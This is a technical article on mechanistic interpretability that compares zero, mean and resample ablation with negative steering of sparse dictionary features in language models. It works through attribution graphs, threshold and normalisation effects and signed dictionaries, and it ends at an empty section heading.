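# Negative steering of sparse features compared with zero, mean and resample ablation

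## Sparse features and why researchers intervene on them

Zero ablation, mean ablation, resample ablation and negative steering are four ways of changing one small part of a language model's internal state, called a *feature*, while the model runs, to find out whether it matters to the output. A feature is a unit that a separate network, a sparse dictionary, has learned to use to describe the model's state. It often responds to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program. Each feature has an activation, a number for how strongly it is present. Zero ablation replaces this number with zero, mean ablation with an average, resample ablation with a value from another input, and negative steering with a value below zero. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by studying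 its internal parts.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token alone, and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

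Each attention layer is paired with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that follows it. The attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's stream. The MLP then processes each token separately, passing its stream through many simple nonlinear units (neurons) and adding the result back, so that x becomes x + MLP(x). At the end of the model, a matrix turns the vector into logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token.

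Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Interventions depend on this. If an experimenter adds a vector halfway through the model, the later layers take the altered sum as input, and any effect shows up in the logits.

The individual numbers in the stream mean little on their own, and on the standard view most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. Researchers use a sparse dictionary to try to find those directions.

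### How a sparse dictionary encodes and decodes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the model's state x at one place, turns it into a list of activations a, one for each feature, and then tries to rebuild the state from them:

a = f(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = Σ a_i d_i + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying x by row i and adding a bias gives the pre-activation of feature i, a number that is large when x points in the row's direction. The function f turns pre-activations into activations. In the second line, each activation a_i scales its feature's decoder direction d_i, a vector with the same number of dimensions as x. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these scaled vectors plus a constant vector b_dec.

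The function f matters most here because it sets a lower limit on the activations. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAEs with a JumpReLU, which also removes weak positive values. Each feature has a threshold θ above zero, and the JumpReLU sets pre-activations below θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. A TopK function keeps the k largest pre-activations on a token and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four features have pre-activations of 4.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −2.0, ReLU gives 4.0, 1.5, 0.3 and 0. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 4.0, 1.5, 0 and 0, as does TopK with k = 2.

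In principle, TopK could let a negative number through if fewer than k pre-activations were positive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, added a ReLU to prevent this, but saw no difference in training because the k largest values are almost always positive. The definition in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) ranks pre-activations by magnitude, so −2.0 would be chosen over 1.5 in the example above. The ReLU matters more under that definition, because without it the result would be a signed dictionary, whose activations can be negative. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a common variant that picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens during training. After training, it switches to a JumpReLU with a threshold derived from the smallest positive activations in a number of batches.

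In all the usual forms, the decoder can add varying amounts of d_i to the reconstruction, or none, but it never subtracts any. Pre-activations of −0.1 and −50 both become zero.

Zero is also by far the commonest value, and training makes it so. With a ReLU, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, which in Templeton and colleagues' version looks like this:

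‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i ‖d_i‖

Every active feature adds to the penalty, so training favours activity only where it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty, weighted by λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active features instead of the size of their activations, and a TopK dictionary needs no penalty because k already limits the number. As a result, most features are inactive on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, which is under 0.03% of even the smallest dictionary.

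A transcoder uses the same two formulas as an SAE but learns to imitate the computation of an MLP layer. Its x is the layer's input, and training compares its output with the layer's output, MLP(x), rather than with x. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example from the first MLP of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The tokens that raise one feature's pre-activation most include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames. They also judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, so transcoder features do not seem harder to interpret. Transcoders can be large, with 163,840 features in each per-layer transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

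A cross-layer transcoder gives each feature several decoder directions, one for its own layer's MLP output and one for each later layer's. Each layer's reconstruction is the sum of the contributions from features at that layer and all earlier layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. On average, 88 features were active per token.

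### The error term

No dictionary of this kind rebuilds the state exactly. The difference between the state and its reconstruction is the error term, ε = x − x̂. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the states in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% in the error.

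The model depends on these remainders more than the percentages suggest. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, they severely disrupted the model. Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE, with 16 million features, into OpenAI's GPT-4, so that the later layers received x̂ in place of x. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, where 0% means as much damage as replacing the whole state with zeros. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeroing the whole state is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

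For this reason experimenters usually leave the error term as it was. Templeton and colleagues split the state into reconstruction and error, change one feature's activation from a_i to a new value a_i′, rebuild, and add the original error back. Everything else cancels, and the edited state is

x′ = x + (a_i′ − a_i) d_i

The edit moves the state only along the feature's decoder direction. If the new value equals the old one, the state doesn't change, so any effect comes from changing the feature and not from the dictionary's reconstruction error. With a transcoder, the same shift applies to the MLP's output. However, the error term may contain part of the concept that the feature represents, and the edit leaves that part unchanged.

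### Attribution graphs

Explaining an output requires knowing how the active features affect one another, as well as which features are active. Transcoders make these connections easy to compute. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j on the same token is a_i (d_i · e_j), where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i and e_j is the encoder row of feature j. The activation a_i varies with the input, while the product of the two vectors is a fixed weight. Ameisen and colleagues extended this method to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and candidate output tokens, and each edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. They keep the contributions linear by holding the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values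 from the original run. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm prunes it to the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output.

Many of the remaining nodes have nearly the same function. On a prompt that calls for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues group the three into one supernode. They group features by hand, relying partly on judgement. An intervention on a supernode changes all of its features at once.

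### Why a graph needs a test in the original model

An attribution graph describes the computation as the dictionary reconstructs it, and the original model may work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a set of test prompts, which excluded those the original model got right with high confidence. For each graph, they add the reconstruction errors back as constants, which makes the outputs match exactly on that graph's prompt. But the two models can still respond differently to a perturbation. When the researchers perturbed both, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, where 1 would mean identical directions, and the discrepancies grew over the layers after that.

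One of their examples shows how a graph can misrepresent a model's computation even when its outputs are right. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, a graph from per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so its graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the reinforcement does occur in the original model, the simpler graph wrongly omits it.

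The nodes are in doubt as well as the edges. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that only the features that closely match a single MLP neuron correspond stably to something in the underlying layer. The others vary more between training runs. Intervening on one of these still has a real effect, because it moves the state along some direction, but a second dictionary might not contain the same feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats feature graphs as hypotheses about a computation. It adds that a linear estimate of a feature's influence is reliable only for small changes, so the estimate can't be relied on when a strong feature is switched off.

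Researchers also can't skip the graph and rely on how strongly a feature responds, because a feature could respond reliably to a concept and have no function. On two prompts that Templeton and colleagues studied closely, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of ablating it was only 0.12, compared with about 0.81 for a gradient-based estimate of influence.

So researchers have to test the graph in the original model. Suppose a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows Michael Jordan features increasing the activation of basketball features. Then suppressing the Michael Jordan features should weaken the basketball features and make the word "basketball" less likely. If it doesn't, either the graph is wrong or the intervention was too weak to show the effect.

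Suppressing a feature means setting its activation a_i to some other value, and leaving its term out of the decoder's sum is the same as choosing zero. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for such experiments, in which the experimenter specifies the layer, token position, feature index and new value for each intervention. Marks and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as the model's score with the new value minus its score on the untouched run, so the measured effect depends on the new value. They use a value from a contrasting input where they have one, zero where they do not, and an average when they test a whole circuit. Ameisen and colleagues often found that zero changed the output too little, and used negative values instead. The same feature, on the same prompt in the same model, can therefore look essential under one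 replacement value and unimportant under another. This raises the question of which conclusions about a mechanism hold when the value changes.

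## Four values to put in a feature's place

Zero ablation, mean ablation, resample ablation and negative steering all make the edit given above, adding (a′ − a) d to the model's state, where a is the feature's activation and d is its decoder direction. They differ only in the value they give the new activation a′. That value determines how far the state moves, whether it moves with d or against it, and at which tokens it changes.

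*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses an early version of this formula, summing the edits for several features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) writes zero ablation as a subtraction, x′ = x − a d, which is the same formula with a′ = 0. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) also removes features from the original state this way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) instead runs the model on the dictionary's reconstruction x̂, sets a feature to zero there, and compares the result with an unedited run on x̂. The edit is still −a d, but the starting state lacks the error term, so the later layers may respond differently.

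Suppose a feature is active on 2% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 when active, and its activation on the token under study is 4. The feature's average activation over all tokens is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. If d has length 1, an edit of −4 moves the state 4 units in the direction opposite to d.

### Zero and the mean

With zero ablation, the experimenter tests what the model would do if the feature were absent. The edit to the example feature is −4. With mean ablation, a′ is 0.1 and the edit is −3.9. This is meant to make the feature uninformative, since a value that is the same on every token gives the later layers no information about this one. A constant zero is uninformative too, but mean ablation keeps the feature's average contribution in place, in case the later layers rely on it.

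In 100 tokens of typical text, the feature is active on about two. Zero ablation changes only those, while mean ablation changes all 100. Mean ablation subtracts an average of 4.9 from the feature's value on each of the two active tokens and adds 0.1 on each of the other 98, so it removes and adds the same total, 9.8. This leaves the average state over the text unchanged, whereas zero ablation shifts it by −0.1 d.

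Zero and mean ablation are both older than sparse dictionaries. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) fixed the activations of single units, or of whole feature maps in convolutional networks, and measured how much performance fell. Fixing a unit at its mean lowered performance more than fixing it at zero, so the paper used zero throughout. If those units were off on most inputs, as sparse features are, this may be because the mean changes a unit's activation on every input, while zero changes it on only a few. The earliest use of mean ablation cited in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) is by Ghorbani and Zou (2020), who replaced components with their averages over the training data.

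A feature's value can also be replaced with a learned constant. Li and Janson point out that a replacement deletes information that later layers need and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one or reach a state that never arose in training. To limit spoofing, they search for the constant that raises the model's loss least, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes these learned constants as an option for finding circuits.

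Li and Janson worked with whole attention heads and MLPs, where the best constant can be far from zero. The example feature is normally inactive on 98% of tokens in ordinary text, and any constant well away from zero would disturb those tokens, so its best constant over such text is probably close to zero.

### Resampling and the choice of donor

In resample ablation, a′ is the feature's value on some other input, the donor. The method comes from causal scrubbing, a procedure for testing explanations of a model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* takes the claim that part of a model doesn't matter to mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. The model may still depend on their usual range and variation, which is why replacing them with huge numbers would wreck almost any model. A value from a random donor keeps the range and variation and breaks only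 the link to the current input. Redwood Research objects to using zero or the mean partly because they remove the variation as well.

In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis being tested determines which donors are allowed. In a toy example, a model reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part C is irrelevant. Under this hypothesis, an experimenter can run the model on 5, 6, 7 and give part A the activation it had on 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Part C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows, and picks donors at random from the permitted ones. If the hypothesis is accurate, the model should perform as well as it did without the swaps.

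The rule for choosing donors therefore determines what a resampling experiment tests. Anything the donor must share with the current input stays fixed, so the experiment tests only what can differ between them. Delisle and Tan use three such rules for single features.

Under *marginal* resampling, the new value can come from any token, including those on which the feature was zero. For the example feature, 98% of draws give zero, which is an edit of −4. The other 2% give a positive value averaging 5, so the edit averages +1. Over many draws the average edit is −3.9, the same as under mean ablation. On inactive tokens, mean ablation always adds 0.1, while marginal resampling leaves 98% of them unchanged and sets the feature to about 5 on the rest. Counting the tokens on which the feature was already active, marginal resampling changes about four tokens in 100.

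*Support-preserving* resampling leaves zeros unchanged and replaces positive activations only with other positive activations. On the token under study, the average edit is +1, so this method is more likely to strengthen the feature than to suppress it. It tests whether the feature's exact strength matters when it is active. If later layers depend only on whether the feature is active, the test may show no effect even though removing the feature would change the output.

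*Position-stratified* resampling also requires the donor token to come from a similar place in the text. Position can matter because models process the start of a text unusually. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found features that are active almost only on the marker that opens the text. They sort positions into eight groups, with narrow ones at the start (the first token, the second, then the third and fourth together) and a single group for everything from the 65th token on. If a group has fewer than 32 positive values, they draw from all positions. They use 16 draws per feature, and their results depend heavily on which of the three rules they apply.

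Another approach is to choose one donor with care. Cunningham and colleagues took sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a matched sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the features' activations at each token, and put some of them into the run on the original sentence. Suppose the example feature, with its activation of 4, responds to the name Bob. Its activation on the matched sentence would be zero, so the edit would be −4, as under zero ablation. If the feature responds to first names in general, its activation might be 3.5, for an edit of only −0.5. A feature for Vanessa might go from 0 to 5, so the method can switch features on as well as off.

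Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* why matched prompts are useful. A model runs many circuits on any prompt, such as those that detect English text or work out that a name should come next. These circuits behave almost identically on two prompts that differ only in the name, so the edit isolates the computation that depends on the name. Nanda reserves "resample ablation" for putting values from the altered prompt into the original run, which tests whether a feature is necessary for the original answer. Putting values from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether the feature is sufficient to restore that answer.

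Matched prompts have drawbacks too. Li and Janson note that the two texts usually have to agree at all but a few token positions, and that for some tasks a suitable pair may not exist. The donor resembles the current input by design, so its activations may still carry information that helps the model with the task.

### Values below zero

Negative steering reverses the feature's contribution, so the state contains a negative multiple of d. The most common form multiplies the activation by a negative steering factor M, so the edit is (M − 1)a. In the example, M = −1 gives a′ = −4 and an edit of −8, and M = −5 gives a′ = −20 and an edit of −24.

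The edits for M = −1 and M = −5 point in the same direction as the zero-ablation edit but are two and six times as large. If the later layers responded in proportion, the effects would also be two and six times as large, and negative steering would only magnify the effect of zero ablation. Nanda's attribution patching uses this kind of proportional estimate, multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. The estimate is only an approximation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make it miss important components.

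A negative multiple also differs from an ablation because it preserves the feature's information. Li and Janson call a replacement a total ablation only if the new value is independent of the input. Multiplying by −5 fails this condition, because dividing a′ by −5 recovers a. The later layers still receive everything the feature encoded about the token, with the sign reversed and at five times the scale.

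The other forms of negative steering clamp the feature at a fixed value. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which follows Templeton and colleagues, steering means setting the activation to a chosen number during inference, whatever it was before. Experimenters may express that number as a multiple of the feature's largest recorded activation. If the example feature's maximum is 10, clamping it at minus twice the maximum sets it to −20. Clamping the feature on every token meets Li and Janson's condition, since the value is always the same, but it also changes the state by a large amount on the 98% of tokens where the feature was inactive.

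Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) avoid this in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* by clamping the feature only where it is active. They also tried negative multipliers, which had more side effects. On the token under study, clamping at −20 and multiplying by −5 both change the activation by −24. Where the activation is 1, the clamp changes it by −21 and the multiplier by −6; where it is 10, the changes are −30 and −60. The clamp's change is nearly as large for a faint activation as for a strong one, while the multiplier's grows in proportion to the activation.

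The table gives the edits to the example feature on the token under study and on a token where it is inactive.

| Replacement | New value a′ | Edit where a = 4 | Edit where a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | none |
| Mean | 0.1 | −3.9 | +0.1 |
| Marginal resample | value from any token | −4 on 98% of draws | none on 98% of draws, about +5 on the rest |
| Support-preserving resample | positive value from another token | +1 on average | none |
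| Position-stratified resample | positive value from a similar position | varies with position | none |
| Matched prompt | value at the same token of the other prompt | −4 or higher | none or positive |
| Multiply by −1 | −a | −8 | none |
| Multiply by −5 | −5a | −24 | none |
| Clamp everywhere | −20 | −24 | −20 |
| Clamp where active | −20 if a > 0 | −24 | none |

An experimenter can also restrict any of these edits to a single token. If the feature is active on that token, clamping everywhere and clamping where active are the same intervention.

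### When zero, the mean and resampling differ

For a rarely active feature, zero ablation, mean ablation and marginal resampling are nearly the same experiment. Zero ablation moves the state by −4, mean ablation by −3.9, and marginal resampling by −4 on 98% of draws. If all three leave the output unchanged, the experimenter has learned little more than from zero ablation alone.

Measurements on ordinary units, rather than sparse features, fit this reasoning. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most involved in various grammatical phenomena and measured the drop in accuracy. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are very close to zero, the correlations between the drops under zero and mean ablation were 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from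 zero, and 0.766 in Gemma. A high correlation means that both methods affect the same phenomena most, though the drops may differ in size.

The methods give different results when a feature is dense, meaning active on a large share of tokens. If the example feature were active on 60% of tokens, still averaging 5 when active, its overall mean would be 3. On a token where its value is 4, zero ablation would still change it by −4, but mean ablation would change it by only −1. Marginal resampling would change it by −4 on 40% of draws and by +1 on average on the others.

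A rare feature can behave like a dense one if the experimenter takes the mean over a narrow task. Suppose every prompt in a dataset asks which sport an athlete plays. A feature for sport might be zero on almost all ordinary text but active on 90% of the tokens that the experimenter edits. If its activation averages 5 when it is active, its mean over those tokens is 4.5. Replacing an activation of 4 with this mean strengthens the feature slightly. If the output doesn't change, the result shows only that small variations in the feature's activation between prompts don't matter. The answer may still depend on the feature being active.

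Differences that are negligible for one feature can also add up over many. Setting every feature in a dictionary to zero leaves only the constant b_dec and the error term, while setting each to its mean leaves the average reconstruction, which may be far from b_dec even if each feature contributes little. The choice matters more when Marks and colleagues replace everything outside a circuit than when they replace one feature. With resampling, the experimenter must also decide whether all the features share a donor, because separate donors can produce combinations of features that never occur together in real text. In causal scrubbing, all the irrelevant inputs to a part of the model take their values from the same random donor, which preserves some of the combinations found in real text.

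With matched prompts, the edit may change nothing. If a feature has an activation of 4 on both prompts, then a′ − a = 0, however much the answer depends on that feature. To find out whether the feature matters, the experimenter has to use a second prompt on which the feature is off, or set the feature to zero directly.

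## What a value below zero does inside the model

### The linear prediction

A change to one feature reaches the output by changing the inputs of later features and of the logits. Take a source feature s with activation a, and a target feature t in a later layer. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the edge from s to t has the strength

A = a · w

The weight w adds up all the linear paths from the decoder directions of s to the encoder row of t, both straight along the residual stream and through attention heads. The pre-activation of t is the sum of its incoming edges, provided that the attention patterns and the normalisation factors keep their original values. If an experimenter multiplies the activation of s by M, this edge becomes MA. With the other edges unchanged, the pre-activation of t changes by

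MA − A = (M − 1)A

A target's pre-activation changes by −A at M = 0, −2A at M = −1 and −6A at M = −5. The example feature from the previous section has an activation of 4. If its weight to the target is 0.5, then A = 2, and the pre-activation falls by 2, 4 and 12 respectively.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that experiments confirm this step almost automatically, because the edge and the intervention use the same decoder and encoder vectors. Later effects are more informative, such as whether a weaker t weakens another feature and then a word. To check such predictions, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes. This test ignored the direction of each change and only removed features, so it is weak evidence about a factor of −5.

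### Where a threshold stops the effect

A target's activation can't fall below zero. If t has a pre-activation h and a threshold θ, and s raises it (so A is positive), then t switches off when

M < 1 − (h − θ)/A

The table shows the activations of five targets, each with a threshold of 1. The source adds 2 to the pre-activations of the first three targets and subtracts 2 from those of the last two.

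| Target | Pre-activation at M = 1 | Activation at M = 1 | At M = 0 | At M = −1 | At M = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised mainly by the source | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised equally by the source and other features | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised mainly by other features | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Held off by the source | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Off with or without the source | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

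For the target that starts at 2.5, zero ablation has the full effect. If the source influenced the output only through targets like this one, zero and −5 would give the same result. The target that starts at 10 loses only a fifth of its activation at zero and switches off only when the factor is below −3.5. A factor that low also overrides the 8 units that other features supply. So if the output changes at −5 but not at zero, the source can suppress this target when given a sufficiently negative factor, but the target did not depend on the source in the original run.

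Logits have no threshold. In the Michael Jordan example, the graph also has a direct edge from the Michael Jordan features to the "basketball" logit. Once the basketball features are off, making the factor more negative has no further effect through them, but the direct contribution to the logit keeps falling in proportion to M − 1.

Thresholds also make the effects of large negative factors uneven. As M becomes more negative, the weakened targets reach zero one after another and can fall no further, while the strengthened ones keep growing because the formula doesn't limit how much activation they can gain.

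All of this describes the dictionary's thresholds. The original model's MLPs have their own nonlinear neurons, so the effect there may level off more gradually or at a different factor.

### Subtracting more than the feature added

At M = 0, the state contains everything except the feature's contribution. Below zero, the edit subtracts more than the feature added, and the excess is subtracted from what other sources contribute along d. Suppose the state's component along d is 6, with 4 from the example feature and 2 from related features and the error term. Zero ablation leaves 2, a factor of −1 leaves −2, and a factor of −5 leaves −18.

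The factor of −1 has therefore more than cancelled the related contributions. This may be useful if the error term holds part of the concept, since zero ablation leaves that part in place. But the experiment then no longer tests one feature alone.

### Features that switch on

The edit raises the pre-activation of any later feature whose encoder row points partly along −d. This applies to the last two targets in the table, but they have different implications for an explanation of the model. The target that starts at 0 switches on as soon as the source is removed, so the source had been suppressing it. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. The target that starts at −5 stays off when the source is removed. It switches on only because the negative value makes the source push it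 up, which never happens at a positive activation.

Connections that have no effect on ordinary text can cause this. Suppose the weight w from s to t is negative and the two features never occur in the same context. Whenever s is active, it pushes t down, but t is already off and the threshold keeps it at zero. The strength of the connection therefore need not reflect any relation between the two concepts. When s is negative, the same connection pushes t up and can switch it on.

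Such weights are common. Ameisen and colleagues call them interference and attribute them to the millions of features that share one residual stream. They sampled 1,000 features and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Large negative weights were much more prominent among all pairs than among the pairs that were sometimes active together. Those weights may still be meaningful, because a strong negative weight may be what keeps two features from being active together. Zero ablation helps distinguish this kind of inhibition from interference, since it lets a feature activate if the source was suppressing it but doesn't activate one that would have been off anyway.

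Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, argue similarly that image models learn negative weights to prevent false alarms, such as a banana feature responding to a duck's bill, rather than to produce large negative values, which a ReLU would set to zero. They also trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, the minimum for an exact solution, each output depended only on its own input. With fewer units, the other inputs both excited and inhibited each output, and the inhibition limited the unwanted excitation. Many negative weights may therefore exist to cancel noise, and reversing the signal that passes through them need not produce anything sensible.

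An attribution graph normally shows only features that were active on the original run, so it is of little use for predicting these effects. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate. The search would have to cover many more candidates to find those that a factor of −5 would activate.

### Normalisation

Most language models divide the residual stream by a measure of its length before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common version, divides by the root mean square of the stream's entries. An edit along d can change this divisor, and therefore how strongly later layers read every other direction.

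Suppose the state has length 20 and its component along d is 4, all of it from the example feature. After the feature is multiplied by M, the length is

√(20² − 4² + (4M)²)

This gives 19.6 at M = 0, 20 at M = −1 and 28 at M = −5. Zero ablation strengthens every direction at right angles to d by about 2%. A factor of −1 leaves them unchanged because it only reflects the state, and a factor of −5 multiplies them by 20/28, or 0.71. At −5, a feature unconnected to the source with a pre-activation of 1.3 would fall to 0.93, below its threshold of 1, and switch off.

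The same shrinkage can make the model less confident. If the top answer's logit is 3 above the next answer's, the top answer is about 20 times as likely. If the edit still makes the state 1.4 times as long at the final normalisation, and changes nothing else, the gap falls to 2.1 and the ratio to about 8.5. Later layers dilute the edit by adding their own outputs, but an answer can still lose probability even if the feature did not contribute to that answer.

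*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) measured a normalisation effect of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The paper studied features whose encoders lie partly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Holding the state constant along one of these directions still lowered the entropy of the output, meaning that the model became more confident. Freezing the normalisation factor substantially reduced this effect. A large negative multiple can change the length of the state much more than holding it constant along one direction, which only removes information.

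Attribution graphs omit this effect because they hold the normalisation factors fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why, in their perturbation tests, the graph's version of the model and the original model gave responses that differed much more in size than in direction.

### Encoding the edited state again

When an experimenter runs the dictionary on the edited state, the edited feature's pre-activation is usually far below zero, so its activation is 0 whether the factor was −1 or −5. The component along −d is still in the state, but it shows up in the error term or in other features whose decoders happen to point that way. A list of active features can therefore make a reversed feature look absent.

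The same problem affects steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour and often compute from pairs of contrasting prompts. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) compared feature activations on the two sides of such pairs. For every behaviour it tested, about 50 of the 100 features with the largest differences had negative differences. Steering vectors therefore work partly by subtracting features, which an SAE can't represent. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains an SAE on the steering vectors themselves, but that SAE still has no negative coefficients, so it has to learn a separate direction to represent a subtraction.

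With a JumpReLU, a dictionary's training excludes values between zero and the threshold as well as negative ones. If the example feature has a threshold of 1, multiplying its activation by 0.1 gives 0.4 and mean ablation gives 0.1, both of which fall in that excluded range. But they also lie between two values that the feature does take, so the state moves only part of the way towards one in which the feature is off. A factor of −5 moves the state well past that point.

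The model may also reach states that correspond to values the dictionary never assigns. Pre-activations are often negative on ordinary text, and the dictionary discards those negative values. Judging whether an edited state is unnatural requires looking at the model's own states, and a later section covers those measurements.

### The case for two-sided features

If the model uses −d to represent something, a negative value has a meaning that the dictionary leaves out. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this is common. For example, a model might represent gender along one direction, where the sign of the coefficient distinguishes "king" from "queen". A dictionary that allows only nonnegative coefficients must either split this direction into two features with opposite decoders or lose one side of it.

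The AbsTopK paper shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each correspond to one step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse codes, with negative values forbidden. Removing that constraint from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In one example, a single feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

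Zhu and colleagues trained dictionaries on four models and tested steering on two of them. They aimed to make the models safer on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, without lowering their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, steering at layer 18 raised the HarmBench score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. MMLU fell from 77.3 to 75.9, 75.0 and 75.2, respectively. Across both models and two layers in each, AbsTopK beat the better of the two nonnegative dictionaries by 0.4 to 2.2 points on HarmBench and by 0.7 to 2.5 on MMLU. These gains are consistent but small, and they could come from better reconstruction as well as from two-sided concepts.

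Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the idea more directly. Each of their features is off in a zone around zero, positive on one side of that zone and negative on the other, with the same decoder direction for both signs. They trained these dictionaries at three places in each of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and compared them with nonnegative dictionaries twice the size.

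With about 64 active features per token, the signed dictionaries with 16,384 features explained nearly the same share of the variance as the nonnegative ones with 32,768 (differences of −0.008 to +0.022). The share of features that never activated was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed dictionaries. So a signed dictionary can describe the same states with half as many features, which would make sense if many directions were two-sided.

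However, the two sides rarely have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 two-sided features and gave two language models example texts for each side, without saying which side was positive. The models described both sides and then classified how they were related. They agreed on 135 features, of which only two (1.5%) showed a coherent opposition. One of the two had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other. The two sides were unrelated for 64% of the features, about the same as the 65% for randomly paired sides.

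The judges agreed only moderately, and both could make at least partial sense of both sides for just 36% of the features. But they correctly recognised all four clear opposites that the researchers had included as a check. The researchers' explanation is that training saves space by pairing features that rarely occur together, whether or not a person would call them opposites. Two features that point in exactly opposite directions can share a decoder direction without loss.

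If a feature responds to formal language, giving it a negative value does not necessarily make the model represent informality. The negative value moves the model's activations opposite to the feature's direction, and that opposite direction may represent something unrelated or nothing that a person could name.

### Pairs with opposite decoders

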